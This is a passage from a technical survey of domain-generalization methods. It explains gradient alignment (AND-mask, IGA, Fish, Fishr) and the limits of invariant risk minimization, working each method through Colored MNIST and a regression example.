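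The seventh is Colored MNIST, where the colour's relation to the label changes but its overall distribution does not. About half the images are red in every environment, including the test environment, so colour alone has the same mean and variance everywhere and CORAL does not penalise it. CORAL does not penalise shape alone either, and the classification loss then favours colour because it predicts the training labels better. Consistent with this, CORAL did no better than ERM on Colored MNIST in DomainBed. Matching features separately within each label would penalise colour, since the share of red images among those with label 1 differs between the training environments.

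## Gradient alignment: AND-mask, IGA, Fish and Fishr

The gradient of the loss depends on both the features and the labels, whereas CORAL's penalty depends only on the features. Comparing gradients across environments can therefore reveal that the relation between features and labels has changed. Let g_e be the gradient of the risk in environment e with respect to the model's weights θ. Training moves the weights against this gradient. Learning to use a feature should take about the same change in the weights in every environment if its relation to the label is the same everywhere, and different changes if the relation varies.

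Four methods build on this idea. AND-mask compares the signs of the environments' gradients, IGA penalizes their variance, and Fish rewards a large inner product between them. Fishr compares environments by how much the gradients of individual examples vary within each one.

### AND-mask

*Learning explanations that are hard to vary* (Parascandolo, Neitz et al., 2020) illustrates the problem with two second-hand books of chess puzzles. A previous owner has marked the solutions with red arrows in one book and with handwritten notes in the other. A reader can solve every puzzle in both books by following the arrows and notes, but this fails on a third book. Ordinary training allows such book-specific rules because it averages gradients, so a change that helps with only one book still lowers the average loss.

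The paper measures patchwork with an inconsistency score. It defines a region containing all the weights that can be reached from the trained weights without changing the loss in environment A by more than a small amount ε. The score is the largest gap between the losses in A and another environment B within this region, across all pairs of environments. In the chess example, removing the part of the model that reads handwriting leaves the loss on the first book unchanged but sharply raises it on the second.

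Near a minimum, the score depends on how sharply each loss curves. It is high if the loss is nearly flat in A but steep in B along the same direction. Averaging hides this. Curvatures of 1 and 0.05 have an average of 0.53, but their geometric mean is only 0.22. Parascandolo and colleagues therefore consider following the geometric mean of the gradients, which slows learning in directions where the environments disagree. But this mean is undefined for gradients of opposite sign, and optimizers such as Adam rescale each component anyway. They settle on a simpler rule for each training step:

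1. Compute the gradient in each of the d environments.
2. For each weight j, compute the agreement |Σ_e sign(g_e,j)|/d, which is 1 if all the signs agree and 0 if they split evenly.
3. Update the weight with the average gradient if the agreement is at least τ, and otherwise leave it unchanged.

Setting τ to 0 gives ordinary training, and setting it to 1 updates a weight only when its gradient has the same sign in every environment. With ten environments, τ = 0.6 requires the same sign in at least eight. If the gradients were pure noise, all ten signs would agree for only 0.2% of the weights.

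To test the mask, the researchers built a data set with a difficult invariant feature and an easy shortcut. Two coordinates place each input on one of two interlocking spirals, one for each class. Another 32 coordinates hold the shortcut. Each of the 32 training environments has its own random vector for one class and uses the negative of that vector for the other. A single linear boundary on these coordinates separates the classes in all the training environments, but the shortcuts are random at test time. AND-mask was the only method to reach perfect test accuracy, and its best setting required all the gradient signs to agree. Standard regularizers, such as dropout, and an adversarial method that matches feature distributions did no better than chance.

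They also treated every photograph in CIFAR-10, a standard image dataset, as its own environment. When the labels were random, an ordinary network memorized them, but raising τ slightly prevented this. With the correct labels, both versions learned and generalized. When a quarter of the labels were shuffled, the masked network's accuracy against those shuffled labels was well below chance because it predicted the true classes. The mask thus discourages memorizing single examples. It would not necessarily remove a widespread bias, because if most cows stand on grass, the gradients from most cow pictures reinforce grass as a cue.

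### IGA

Koyama and Yamaguchi (2020), in *When can we formulate the Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem as an invariance problem?*, compare the sizes of the gradients as well as their signs. They imagine specializing the model by taking one gradient step in a single environment. If the relation between features and label is invariant, the specialized models should make the same predictions. The average divergence between these models and one that takes a step on the average risk is approximately proportional to the variance of the gradients. Their method, Inter-environment Gradient Alignment (IGA), therefore minimizes

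average of R_e(θ − αḡ) + λ · average of ‖g_e − ḡ‖²,

where ḡ is the average gradient. The first term is the average risk after one step of size α, and the second is the variance of the gradients, summed over the weights.

This sum is less sensitive than a sign mask to how the inputs are coded. Koyama and Yamaguchi tested IGA and AND-mask on a set of small linear problems, some versions of which mix the inputs with a matrix. Mixing preserves the information, but each weight then acts on a blend of invariant and spurious features. With five environments, mixing the inputs raised AND-mask's error on one problem from 0% to 46%, while IGA's stayed at 0%. But ERM's error on that problem was at most 3%, and on a second problem IGA was hardly better than ERM, with both at about 36%. These tests therefore show a weakness of AND-mask more clearly than a strength of IGA.

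The researchers built their own test by adding a blue channel to Colored MNIST. The proportion of images with blue on varies between environments. Labels are flipped in 25% of the images with blue off and 75% of those with it on, so a high digit usually has label 1 when blue is off and label 0 when it is on. The best invariant classifier must use both shape and blue, but a method that matches feature distributions would discard blue because its frequency changes. The table gives the lowest accuracy over the training and test environments.

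| Method | Colored MNIST | With the blue channel |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 17.2% | 17.6% |
| IRM | 59.2% | 43.0% |
| IGA | 62.0% | 59.4% |
| Best classifier using shape alone | 75% | 25% |
| Best invariant classifier | 75% | 75% |

With the blue channel, IGA is far more accurate than shape alone allows, so the network must be using blue. But IGA needed the whole training set at every step, because sampling noise in small batches inflates its penalty, as it does IRMv1's. Koyama and Yamaguchi could not train a good model on small batches, so they could not apply the method to larger image datasets.

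### Fish

Shi, Seely and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization*, raise a different objection to IGA. If the ERM solution is already optimal in every training environment, all the gradients are zero and so is their variance, which makes IGA identical to ERM. They instead reward the inner product of the gradients and minimize

average of R_e(θ) − γ · average of g_i · g_j over pairs of environments.

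A positive inner product means that a small step that lowers the risk in one environment also lowers it in the other. Optimizing this directly requires second derivatives, which are expensive for a large network. Fish approximates it with ordinary gradient steps:

1. Make a copy θ̃ of the weights θ.
2. Go through the environments in random order. In each one, draw a batch of data and take a gradient step of size α on the copy.
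3. Move θ a fraction of the way toward θ̃, and repeat.

The inner product enters because each step starts where the previous one ended. Suppose there are two environments, A and B, and the first step is in A. The second step then uses the gradient of B at the new point, which is approximately

g_B(θ − αg_A) ≈ g_B − αH_B g_A,

where H_B is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the risk in B. The two steps together give

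θ − θ̃ ≈ α(g_A + g_B) − α²H_B g_A.

If B comes first, the last term is α²H_A g_B instead. The average of these two terms is

(α²/2)(H_B g_A + H_A g_B) = (α²/2)∇(g_A · g_B),

by the product rule. Moving θ toward θ̃ therefore lowers the average risk and raises the inner product, without computing a Hessian. With two environments, the weight γ on the inner product works out as α/4.

Shi and colleagues first tried this on a linear classifier with four binary features. The first feature predicts the label with 93% accuracy in every environment. Each environment also has its own spurious feature, which is 97% accurate there. ERM relied mainly on the two spurious features from the training environments, and its accuracy fell from 97% in training to 57% at test. Fish was 93% accurate in both, though it still gave each of the spurious features half the weight of the invariant one.

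In a second experiment, a network had to tell squares from ovals. Each training environment had two colours of its own, one for each shape, so the network could either learn the shapes or memorize the colours. At test time, the colours came from the same set but had no relation to shape. With ten environments, Fish reached 100% and ERM stayed at 50%, the level of random guessing. Fish also fell to 50% when its batches mixed examples from different environments. Reptile, an earlier algorithm that uses the same loop but takes all the batches in each loop from one environment, stayed at 50% however many environments there were. ERM reached 95% only with 40 or more environments, presumably because memorizing 80 colours is harder than learning two shapes.

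### Fishr

An average gradient hides disagreement between the examples in an environment. Ramé and colleagues therefore compute a gradient for every example and take the variance of each component within the environment. This gives a vector v_e with one entry per weight. Fishr adds to the average risk the penalty

λ · average of ‖v_e − v̄‖²,

where v̄ is the average of these vectors over the environments.

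In Colored MNIST, Fishr penalizes a classifier that uses only colour but not one that uses only the digit. Let z be 1 for red and −1 for green, and let p be the predicted probability that the label Y is 1. With cross-entropy loss, an example's gradient with respect to the weight on colour is (p − Y)z. For the colour-only classifier, the variance of this gradient is 0.16 in the first training environment, where colour predicts the label correctly 80% of the time, and 0.09 in the second, where it does so 90% of the time. For the digit-only classifier, the corresponding variance is 0.19 in both environments.

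Fishr's name refers to the Fisher information. For a classifier, this is the average outer product of an example's gradient with itself, with labels drawn from the classifier's own predictions. It approximates the Hessian, which describes the curvature of the loss. Replacing the drawn labels with the real ones gives the *empirical* Fisher information, whose diagonal contains the variances v_e when the average gradient is zero. Matching the variances should therefore also match the curvature of the loss across environments.

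Ramé and colleagues use this link to extend the argument behind AND-mask. They show that, near a common minimum and with diagonal Hessians, the inconsistency score is the largest sum, over pairs of environments, of the difference in risk and ε times the largest ratio of curvatures. On Colored MNIST, Fishr reduced the differences in both risk and curvature. The squared difference between the two training risks fell from 0.01 with ERM to about 0.000004 with Fishr, and the squared distance between the diagonals of the Hessians fell from 0.29 to 0.00027.

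Ramé and colleagues acknowledge that theory does not fully justify replacing the true Fisher information with the empirical one. For the output weight above, the Hessian is the average of p(1 − p)z², and the mean squared gradient is the average of (p − Y)²z². These agree if the classifier is calibrated, but a classifier that relies on colour cannot be calibrated in both environments. Its Hessian is 0.1275 in both, because the formula does not involve the labels. Fishr therefore exposes colour here through the difference in how often the classifier is wrong, not through a difference in curvature. On the last layer, this makes Fishr close to a variance penalty on the risks. They prove this for the classifier's constant term, where the average squared gradient is exactly the mean squared error. For the other weights, Fishr compares errors weighted by the square of each feature.

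They then ran the original Colored MNIST program with only the penalty changed:

| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 86.4% | 14.0% |
| IRMv1 | 71.0% | 65.6% |
| V-REx | 71.7% | 67.2% |
| Fishr, all weights | 69.6% | 71.2% |
| Fishr, classifier only | 71.0% | 69.5% |
| Fishr, representation only | 65.6% | 73.8% |

The last row has the best test accuracy but is not the most invariant. A network that ignored colour would be equally accurate in training and test, but this one is eight points more accurate in test, where the colours are reversed. A rule that predicted the opposite of what the colour indicates in one case out of nine, and followed the digit in the rest, would show about the same gap.

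Fishr adds little computation because it applies the penalty only to the classifier. It increased training time by 2.7% on one image dataset, whereas Fish takes several times as long as ERM when there are several environments. Fish and Fishr both averaged 67.1% accuracy on DomainBed, compared with 66.6% for ERM, when hyperparameters were chosen without test data.

### Gradients in the regression example

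The regression example shows what these comparisons accept. To keep the numbers small, take half the squared error as the loss. The gradient for the predictor aX1 + bX2 is then

(s(a + b − 1), s(a + 2b − 2) + b),

with one component for each weight. The table compares the two single-input predictors at s = 10 and s = 20.

| Quantity | Predict X1 | Predict X2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient at s = 10 | (0, −10) | (0, 1) |
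| Gradient at s = 20 | (0, −20) | (0, 1) |
| Variance of the gradients (IGA) | 25 | 0 |
| Inner product (Fish) | 200 | 1 |
| Inner product divided by the gradients' lengths | 1 | 1 |
| Fishr penalty | about 230,000 | 125 |
| Derivative in the IRMv1 penalty | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |

The gradient at the causal predictor is not zero because X2 contains the noise in Y, which X1 cannot predict. Adding some X2 to the predictor therefore lowers the risk in both environments, and lowers it more where the noise is larger.

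IGA's penalty vanishes only if a = 0 and b = 1, so it favours the spurious input. The gradient there is (0, 1) in both environments, which means the weight on X2 is slightly too large in both. When gradients are equal, the same small step would help in every environment, but the predictor may not be optimal in any of them, and here the gradients differ again after that step.

IRMv1 instead requires only the derivative with respect to the number that multiplies the finished prediction to be zero. For "predict X1", this derivative is 0 in both environments because the unused input X2 does not enter it. For "predict X2", it is 1 in both environments, so the derivatives are equal but not zero. IRMv1 therefore accepts "predict X1" and rejects "predict X2", while IGA does the opposite.

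Koyama and Yamaguchi's own linear example also has equal gradients that are not zero. In it, X1 causes Y, and the strength of Y's effect on X2 varies between environments. The variance of the gradients is zero only for the predictor 2X1, whose errors are uncorrelated with Y, so adding X2 would not improve it in any environment. With half the squared error as the loss, the gradient at 2X1 is (1, 0) in every environment, and a step of size 1 leads to "predict X1". IGA therefore finds the cause here, but only because its objective measures the risk after a step, and only if the step size α is right. In the regression example, the best step from "predict X2" only lowers the weight on X2 to 0.97.

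At high penalty weights, IGA approaches the same predictor as V-REx in this example and in the variants where only one of the variances changes. In each case, the risk is a fixed part plus the changing variance times a factor that is a square or a sum of squares. V-REx requires this factor to be zero and IGA requires its slope to be zero, and both conditions hold at the same predictor weights. IGA therefore finds X1 if only the noise in X2 changes, but it has the same weakness as V-REx when the noise in Y changes.

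AND-mask does not protect the causal predictor either. At "predict X1", the gradient with respect to the weight on X2 is negative in both environments, so the mask allows that weight to grow. With small steps, training that starts there ends at 0.09·X1 + 0.91·X2, the least-squares solution for s = 10. The signs disagree only when the weight on X2 is between 0.91 and 0.95, where the mask blocks further changes to it. Ramé and colleagues mention such dead zones, in which a model can get stuck, as a drawback of masking. If only the noise in X2 doubled, which IGA handles correctly, AND-mask would still stop with a weight of 0.83 on X2.

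Fish's inner product is higher for X1 (200) than for X2 (1), but large gradients also raise it, and "always 0" scores 1,000. If γ is above about 0.014, the objective has no minimum, because the reward grows faster than the risk as the weights move away from sensible values. Shi and colleagues normalized the inner product when they optimized it directly, to keep the gradients from exploding. But the normalized score is 1 for both X1 and X2, and the risk term then favours X2. The Fish algorithm itself hardly departs from ERM here. With steps of size 0.01, it settles at a weight of 0.938 on X2, compared with 0.9375 for ERM.

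In *How Does Distribution Matching Help Domain Generalization*, Dong, Gong and colleagues (2024) use information theory to argue that matching gradients and matching representations are complementary, and that neither is enough alone. Their method aligns both. But combining IGA with exact covariance matching would still fail on the regression example, because the only linear feature that passes the covariance test is always 0.

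### Distilling reasoning into language models

*Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation* (Cheng, Dai and Sun, 2026) applies gradient alignment to *distillation*, which trains a small language model on worked solutions written by a larger one. The small model may learn to associate a style of reasoning with the subject matter, and then fail on a problem with the same logic in another field. The method therefore treats subject areas as environments. GPT-4.5 extracted the logical structure of each problem and wrote four versions of it, set in mathematics, medicine, law and science. The four versions require the same reasoning, so differences between their gradients should mostly reflect the subject.

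The method is also called IGA, but it is closer to AND-mask than to Koyama and Yamaguchi's penalty. For each weight, it computes the variance V of the gradient over the four versions and multiplies the average gradient by exp(−τV). This factor is near 1 if the gradients agree and near 0 if they differ widely. The method then converts the result into an update for the small set of adapter weights being trained.

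This factor is never exactly zero, so the masked gradient is zero only where the average gradient is. In the regression example, training with the soft mask would therefore still end at the ERM solution. It would move away from "predict X1" extremely slowly, because the factor for the weight on X2 is about 4 millionths there at τ = 0.5, the value Cheng and colleagues use. In a language model, by contrast, many settings of the weights fit the training data about equally well, so slowing some changes can affect which one training reaches.

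Their student model was LLaMA-2-7B, and they tested it on reasoning problems unlike those in training:

| Benchmark | Ordinary fine-tuning | V-REx | Soft gradient mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARB (advanced reasoning) | 65.1% | 69.8% | 79.4% |
| LogiQA 2.0 (logic) | 61.2% | 64.9% | 74.8% |
| ReClor (reading and logic) | 70.3% | 73.1% | 82.1% |
| MATH, transfer between fields | 58.4% | 61.3% | 71.6% |

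The gains over ordinary fine-tuning range from 11.8 to 14.3 percentage points. Accuracy also rose by about seven to nine points on problems like those in training, which means much of the improvement is not specific to unfamiliar problems.

Most of the gain comes from the rewritten problems. On the first three benchmarks, the full method beat ordinary fine-tuning by 13.2 points on average. Training on the four versions and simply averaging the gradients gave 9.1 of these points, and the mask added the other 4.1. Replacing the soft mask with AND-mask's sign rule lowered accuracy by 2.1 points. The mask needed matched problems. Accuracy fell by 5.8 points when the researchers grouped unrelated problems, whose gradients differ because the problems differ in logic as well as in subject.

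The rewritten problems also make it easy to overestimate the result. When versions of the same problem appeared in both the training and the test data, measured accuracy rose by another 10.3 points, apparently because the model recognized logical structures it had already seen. The main results use a split that keeps all versions of a problem on the same side.

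## Too few environments and too flexible networks

The regression example has one spurious input, and two environments are enough to identify it. Photographs can have hundreds of spurious features, while most data sets have only a handful of environments. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* derives how many environments IRM needs in a model with any number of spurious features. Large neural networks can also fit their training data so closely that the penalties are near zero whether or not the network uses spurious features.

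### The Gaussian model

The label y is 1 with probability η and −1 otherwise. Each example has some invariant features, which are Gaussian with mean yμ_c and variance σ_c², and d_e spurious features, which are Gaussian with mean yμ_e and variance σ_e². The mean μ_c and variance σ_c² are the same in every environment, while μ_e and σ_e² vary. The learner observes a function of all these features that preserves their information. It has unlimited data from each environment, so there is no sampling error.

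For a feature with mean ym and variance v, the log-odds of the label are 2m/v times the feature, plus a constant. The best coefficient is therefore 2m/v, so the feature gives an invariant predictor exactly when m/v is the same in every environment.

A single spurious feature usually fails this test, but a combination of several can pass it. Let p be a vector of length 1. The combination p·z_e of the spurious features z_e has mean y(p·μ_e) and variance σ_e², so its best coefficient is the same everywhere if, for some fixed number μ̃,

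p·μ_e = σ_e² μ̃ in every environment.

The mean and the variance then rise and fall together. Each environment adds one linear equation in d_e unknowns, so a solution exists whenever there are at most d_e environments and their means are linearly independent.

Take two spurious features, A and B, and two environments:

| Quantity | Environment 1 | Environment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of A and of B | 1 | 2 |
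| Mean of A when y = 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Mean of B when y = 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Best coefficient for A alone | 4 | 1 |
| Best coefficient for B alone | 2 | 3 |
| Mean of A + 3B when y = 1 | 5 | 10 |
| Variance of A + 3B | 10 | 20 |
| Best coefficient for A + 3B | 1 | 1 |

Suppose we add one invariant feature with mean y and variance 1, and both labels are equally common. The invariant feature alone predicts the label with 84% accuracy. Combined with A + 3B, it reaches 97% in the first environment and 99% in the second. The combined predictor satisfies the exact IRM constraint and has lower risk, so IRM selects it. If the means of A and B change sign at test time, its accuracy falls to 21% in the first environment and 5% in the second.

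With this false solution, the probability of the label given the representation is the same in both training environments, so the problem does not come from replacing the constraint with a gradient penalty, as it does in the two-bit problem.

### Counting environments in the linear case

The paper's theorem generalizes the example to any linear mixture of the features. With d_e environments or fewer, and linearly independent means, some predictor that uses spurious features satisfies the IRM constraint and has a lower risk than the best invariant predictor. With more than d_e environments, and under conditions that exclude special cases, every predictor that satisfies the constraint either uses only the invariant features or ignores its input altogether. The earlier theorem for linear models required more environments and gave no lower limit on the number needed.

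The false predictor need not use the invariant features. In the example, A + 3B alone is right 94% and 99% of the time. In general, it makes fewer errors than the invariant features in any environment where its mean divided by its standard deviation exceeds ‖μ_c‖/σ_c, provided the labels are not too unbalanced. The researchers simulated how often this happens when the means are drawn from a Gaussian distribution and the variances are 1. The purely spurious predictor had the advantage until the number of environments reached roughly the number of spurious features minus the number of invariant ones.

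They also trained a model with three invariant and six spurious features. The invariant features allowed 71.9% accuracy, while the spurious ones allowed 99.8% as long as their correlations held. With up to six environments, IRM usually performed like ERM and failed when the correlations reversed. With seven or more, it came close to the best invariant predictor. But training was unstable and often collapsed to the ERM solution until the researchers carefully tuned the penalty weight and learning rate.

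The threshold may be one environment higher than the theorem suggests, because one of the theorem's conditions cannot hold with exactly d_e + 1 environments. A false solution can then remain if the variances differ between environments. Suppose there is a single spurious feature, with mean y and variance 1 in one environment and mean 2y and variance 3 in the other. Multiply the invariant feature by 2.41 and add the spurious one. The result has mean 3.41y and variance 6.83 in the first environment, and mean 4.41y and variance 8.83 in the second, so its best coefficient is 1 in both. This combination is right 90% and 93% of the time, compared with 84% for the invariant feature, so IRM would select it. A third environment would normally rule it out. Such solutions are isolated points, so gradient descent may well not find them.

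### The nonlinear case

Arjovsky and colleagues had hoped that each environment would also remove one degree of freedom from a nonlinear solution. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* constructs a counterexample. The spurious features have variance 1, and a ball of radius √(εd_e), for some ε above 1, surrounds each training mean μ_e and its negative −μ_e, where the examples with label −1 lie. The representation keeps only the invariant features inside these balls and all features outside them, where the predictor is the same as ERM's.

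Almost no training data lie outside the balls. With d_e = 1000, a typical example is about 31.6 from its mean, because the squares of a thousand small deviations add up to about 1000. Take ε = 1.5, which gives a radius of 38.7. The share of examples outside is then at most

p = exp(−d_e · min(ε − 1, (ε − 1)²)/8) = exp(−31.25) ≈ 3 × 10⁻¹⁴.

A training set would need tens of trillions of examples to contain one of them. The IRMv1 penalty is of order p², multiplied by a factor that grows with d_e. If the squared lengths of the means are also about 1000, the penalty is below roughly 10⁻²³, and even with a weight of a million it would add only about 10⁻¹⁷ to the objective. Using the spurious features outside the balls lowers the risk by an amount of order p, which is far larger than p². This predictor can therefore have a lower objective value than the truly invariant one, even at very high penalty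 weights.

Now consider a test environment whose mean is at least (√ε + δ)√d_e away from every training mean and every mirror image. With E training environments, the predictor agrees with ERM on all but a share

q = (2E/(√π · δ)) · exp(−δ²)

of the test examples. With ten environments and δ = 3, q is about 0.0005. If the new mean also reverses the training correlations strongly enough to outweigh the invariant features, the error rate is above 97.5% minus q. This last step assumes that ERM's weights on the spurious features help in every training environment.

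The distance condition is conservative. If the test mean is a distance D from a training mean, an example's squared distance from that training mean is about D² + 1000. So most examples fall outside a ball of radius 38.7 once D exceeds about 22, and two means drawn from a standard Gaussian are typically 45 apart. But reversing the correlations is not enough to make the predictor fail. If the test mean is exactly −μ_e for some training environment e, nearly all examples fall inside the balls and the predictor works. For it to fail, the reversed correlations must come in a combination that training did not include.

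The theorem shows only that a bad solution exists, and training may not find it. A network could behave well in a region where it has no data, but no method that relies only on training data can guarantee that it will. Still, the existence of a bad solution rules out a guarantee based on the number of environments, like the one for the linear case. A guarantee would need environments that roughly cover the space of possible spurious features, and the paper argues that ERM should then do just as well.

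Claims that IRM finds causes therefore depend heavily on assumptions about the environments. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (Fokoué, 2026), a review of causal methods, states that any solution of the exact IRM problem recovers the causal features if there is "sufficient environment diversity", meaning that the environments span the distributions that interventions can produce. The review doesn't specify how many environments this takes, but even in the linear Gaussian model the condition requires more environments than spurious features. The review then recommends IRMv1 as a remedy for distribution shift, although its proposition concerns the exact constraint.

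### What carries over to variance penalties

A variance penalty can reject the combination A + 3B because it is more accurate in the second environment than in the first. But if the spurious features have the same variance σ_e² in every environment, the construction also equalizes the risks. In that case, as mentioned earlier, no penalty weight makes V-REx prefer the invariant predictor.

If the variances differ, one can instead choose a direction in which the mean is proportional to the standard deviation. In the example this is about 0.32A + 0.37B, which predicts the label with the same 98% accuracy in both environments. Its cross-entropy losses still differ between environments, so this second result applies only when the risk is the error rate. Both results require the number of environments to be at most d_e.

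The nonlinear result extends more easily to other objectives. The constructed predictor agrees with the invariant one on all but a fraction p of the training data, so its error rates in different environments differ by at most p and their variance is at most p²/4. It fails in the same way at test time, whichever objective is used to select it.

### Networks that fit the training data perfectly

If a regression network fits every training target exactly, several invariance penalties are zero whichever features it uses, even with enough environments. Its risk is 0 in each environment, so the variance of the risks is 0. Every error is also 0, so the derivative in the IRMv1 penalty vanishes, as do the gradients that IGA and Fishr compare. CORAL's penalty need not vanish, because it compares the features themselves.

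A classifier trained with cross-entropy can come close to zero loss but never reaches it. If it gives every training example log-odds of 20 in favour of the correct label, its loss is about 2 × 10⁻⁹ and the squared derivative is about 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁵. Even with a penalty weight of a million, the penalty adds less to the objective than the loss does.

*Malign Overfitting* (Wald, Yona and colleagues, 2022) studies IRMv1 with linear classifiers that can separate the training labels perfectly. It shows that with a logistic loss and a small penalty on the size of the weights, the solution approaches the maximum-margin classifier as the weight penalty goes to zero. This classifier, the one that leaves the widest gap between the two classes, depends only on the pooled data, so the division into environments no longer has any effect.

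Their main theorem covers every learning method, not only IRMv1. Each example is Gaussian with mean y(μ_c + θμ_s), where μ_c is an invariant direction, μ_s is a spurious direction at right angles to it, and θ is a number between −1 and 1 that depends on the environment. The robust error of a classifier is its highest error rate over all values of θ. For suitable signal strengths and a large enough number of dimensions, the following hold, each with a probability of at least 99%:

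- A simple average of the training examples, each multiplied by its label, separates the training data with a margin.
- Any classifier that separates the training data with at least a given margin has a robust error of at least 50%.
- A two-stage method that does not always fit its training data has a robust error as low as one likes.

The required margin can be arbitrarily small, so the second statement covers practically every perfect fit. Using μ_c as the weights gives an invariant classifier that separates the data. But the learner does not know μ_c, so no method can reliably tell this classifier apart from the others that separate the data.

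Any learned classifier is in effect a weighted sum of the training examples, each multiplied by its label. In high dimensions, the examples are nearly at right angles to one another, so the classifier can fit an example with a margin only by giving that example enough positive weight. If θ is 1 in the first environment and 0 in the second, every example from the first environment adds some of μ_s to the sum. The classifier could remove μ_s only if the weights on these examples cancelled out, and then it could no longer fit them all.

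Wald and colleagues simulated this case with 800 examples from the first environment and 100 from the second. With few dimensions, IRMv1, V-REx and CORAL were clearly more robust than ERM. Above about 100 dimensions, the methods began to fit the training data perfectly and their robust accuracy approached that of ERM, with IRMv1 becoming almost identical to it. CORAL's failure shows that a penalty can lose its effect even when zero training loss does not force the penalty to be zero.

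The two-stage method avoids the problem by imposing invariance on a very small model. It first trains a separate classifier on half the data from each environment. It then uses the other half to choose two weights, v₁ and v₂, for combining the classifiers, and requires the combined classifier's average output for positive examples to be the same in both environments. If θ is 1 in the first environment and 0.5 in the second, and sampling error is negligible, the two classifiers are μ_c + μ_s and μ_c + 0.5μ_s. Subtracting half the first from the second leaves 0.5μ_c, which has no spurious part.

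One experiment tried a version of this on Waterbirds, a set of pictures of water and land birds pasted onto water or land backgrounds. It penalized the difference in the rate of missed positives between the two backgrounds, to make the rates equal. With an ordinary linear classifier, the penalty worked until the classifier had about 1,000 features and could fit the training data perfectly. In the two-stage method, the same penalty reduced the difference by an average of 20%, however many features there were.

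The theorem does not apply to models that do not fit the training data perfectly. The IRM networks in the original Colored MNIST experiment reached only 71% training accuracy, so they had not memorized the flipped labels. But adding an invariance penalty does not guarantee invariance in a large network trained to zero error.

### The information bottleneck

Label noise prevents a perfect fit in Colored MNIST, but people label most photographs from the object alone and make few mistakes. Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021), in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, call the invariant features *fully informative* if the rest of the input adds no further information about the label. They argue that IRM fails in classification when the invariant features are fully informative, and that it then needs a second principle.

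Their simplest example has an invariant bit that equals the label and a spurious bit that agrees with the label in a fraction p_e of the cases in environment e. A linear classifier makes no errors in any environment if its weight on the invariant bit is larger than the absolute value of its weight on the spurious bit. All these classifiers satisfy the IRM constraint when the loss counts errors, and even infinitely many environments of this kind cannot distinguish them. They all stay correct as long as the spurious input is 0 or 1. But if it is 10 in a new environment, a classifier with weights of 1 on the invariant bit and 0.5 on the spurious input misclassifies every case where the invariant bit is 0.

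An information bottleneck favours representations that carry as little information as possible while still predicting the label. If an invariant bit and a spurious bit agree 90% of the time, a representation containing both has an entropy of 1.47 bits, while the invariant bit alone has an entropy of 1 bit and predicts equally well. IB-IRM therefore selects the predictor with the lowest entropy among invariant predictors with sufficiently low risk.

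The bottleneck cannot replace the invariance constraint. Suppose the label depends on two invariant bits and some noise, and a spurious bit copies the label with less noise. The spurious bit has lower entropy than the two invariant bits together and predicts the label better, so only the invariance constraint can exclude it. Ahuja and colleagues prove that IB-IRM works in two cases in their linear models. In the first, the features are fully informative, and both ERM and IRM fail. The second is the regression setting of the original IRM theorem, with more than twice as many suitable environments as inputs. ERM fails there even with a bottleneck.

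The first guarantee requires the invariant features to stay within the range seen in training. Without this requirement, no method can guarantee success in classification if the training data leave a gap between the classes, because several boundaries then fit the data equally well but classify other points differently. Linear regression does not need the requirement, because a line fitted in one range determines its values everywhere.

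In practice, the method replaces entropy with the variance of the model's output and adds it to the IRMv1 objective with a weight γ. In the regression example, the variance term alone divides the ERM weights by 1 + γ, so the effect X2 still has 15 times as much weight as the cause X1. With a very large IRMv1 penalty, the choice is between predicting X1, which has an average risk of 15 plus a variance penalty of 15γ, and always predicting 0, which has a risk of 30. The combined objective therefore selects X1 only if γ is below 1.

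The table shows test accuracy with and without the bottleneck. In the first version of Colored MNIST, the digit fully determines the label, and the second version is the original. Terra Incognita contains photographs of wild animals, and COCO is an object-recognition data set.

| Data | ERM | ERM with bottleneck | IRM | IRM with bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, digit determines label | 60.3% | 71.8% | 61.5% | 71.8% |
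| Colored MNIST, original | 16.8% | 50.2% | 67.0% | 67.7% |
| Terra Incognita | 49.8% | 56.4% | 54.6% | 54.1% |
| COCO | 22.7% | 31.7% | 18.5% | 25.1% |

Adding the bottleneck to IRM clearly raises accuracy on the first version of Colored MNIST and on COCO and hardly changes it on the original Colored MNIST, as the theory predicts. It does not help IRM on Terra Incognita, where the theory also predicts a gain. Adding the bottleneck to ERM brings by far its largest gain on the original Colored MNIST, where the theory predicts that this combination fails, but accuracy is still only 50%, no better than random guessing. On the two photographic data sets, ERM with the bottleneck did better than IRM with the bottleneck. On a synthetic version of the cow and camel problem, IRM with the bottleneck made no errors with three environments but had an error rate of 43% with six, while ERM with the bottleneck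 stayed at 2%. Combining IRM with the bottleneck therefore gives an objective that is hard to tune, and Ahuja and colleagues acknowledge that it inherits the known problems of the IRMv1 penalty.

### How much data IRM and ERM need

None of this makes ERM the better choice in general. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (Ahuja, Wang and colleagues, 2020) compares how many examples ERM and IRM need, assuming a finite set of candidate models and bounded losses and gradients.

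If only the inputs shift between environments and the expected label given the whole input stays the same, both methods approach the same predictor. Their bounds on the required number of examples are similar, so neither has a clear advantage.

The result is different when the inputs include an effect of the label or share a hidden cause with it. ERM then converges to the wrong predictor even with unlimited data, as in the regression example. If IRM's constraint has a tolerance of ε, IRM comes within a distance of order √ε of the right predictor using on the order of 1/ε² examples, so halving the distance takes about 16 times as many examples.

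This advantage depends on having many environments. For polynomial models of degree k with n inputs, the guarantee assumes on the order of nᵏ environments, which means hundreds for a quadratic model with 20 inputs. Ahuja and colleagues still found the expected pattern in experiments with far fewer. They made three versions of Colored MNIST in which the colour was an effect of the label, shared a hidden cause with it, or both. IRM was much more robust than ERM on all three, but the two performed about equally on a fourth version, in which only the selection of images linked colour to digit.

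### Extrapolating the penalty

Yoshida and Slavakis attribute the weakness of IRMv1 to similar environments combined with flexible networks. Under their bound, a low training loss forces a low penalty, which matters especially for a large network that can reach a low loss through spurious features. In their Colored MNIST runs, the IRMv1 penalty was close to zero over the last 50 epochs, yet test accuracy was lower than with their own penalties.

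Their remedy borrows the idea of extrapolation from V-REx. The IRMv1 penalty averages the derivatives in an environment and then squares the result. Yoshida and Slavakis square each example's derivative first:

J_e = average over environment e of (d/dw ℓ(w·Φ(X), Y) at w = 1)²,

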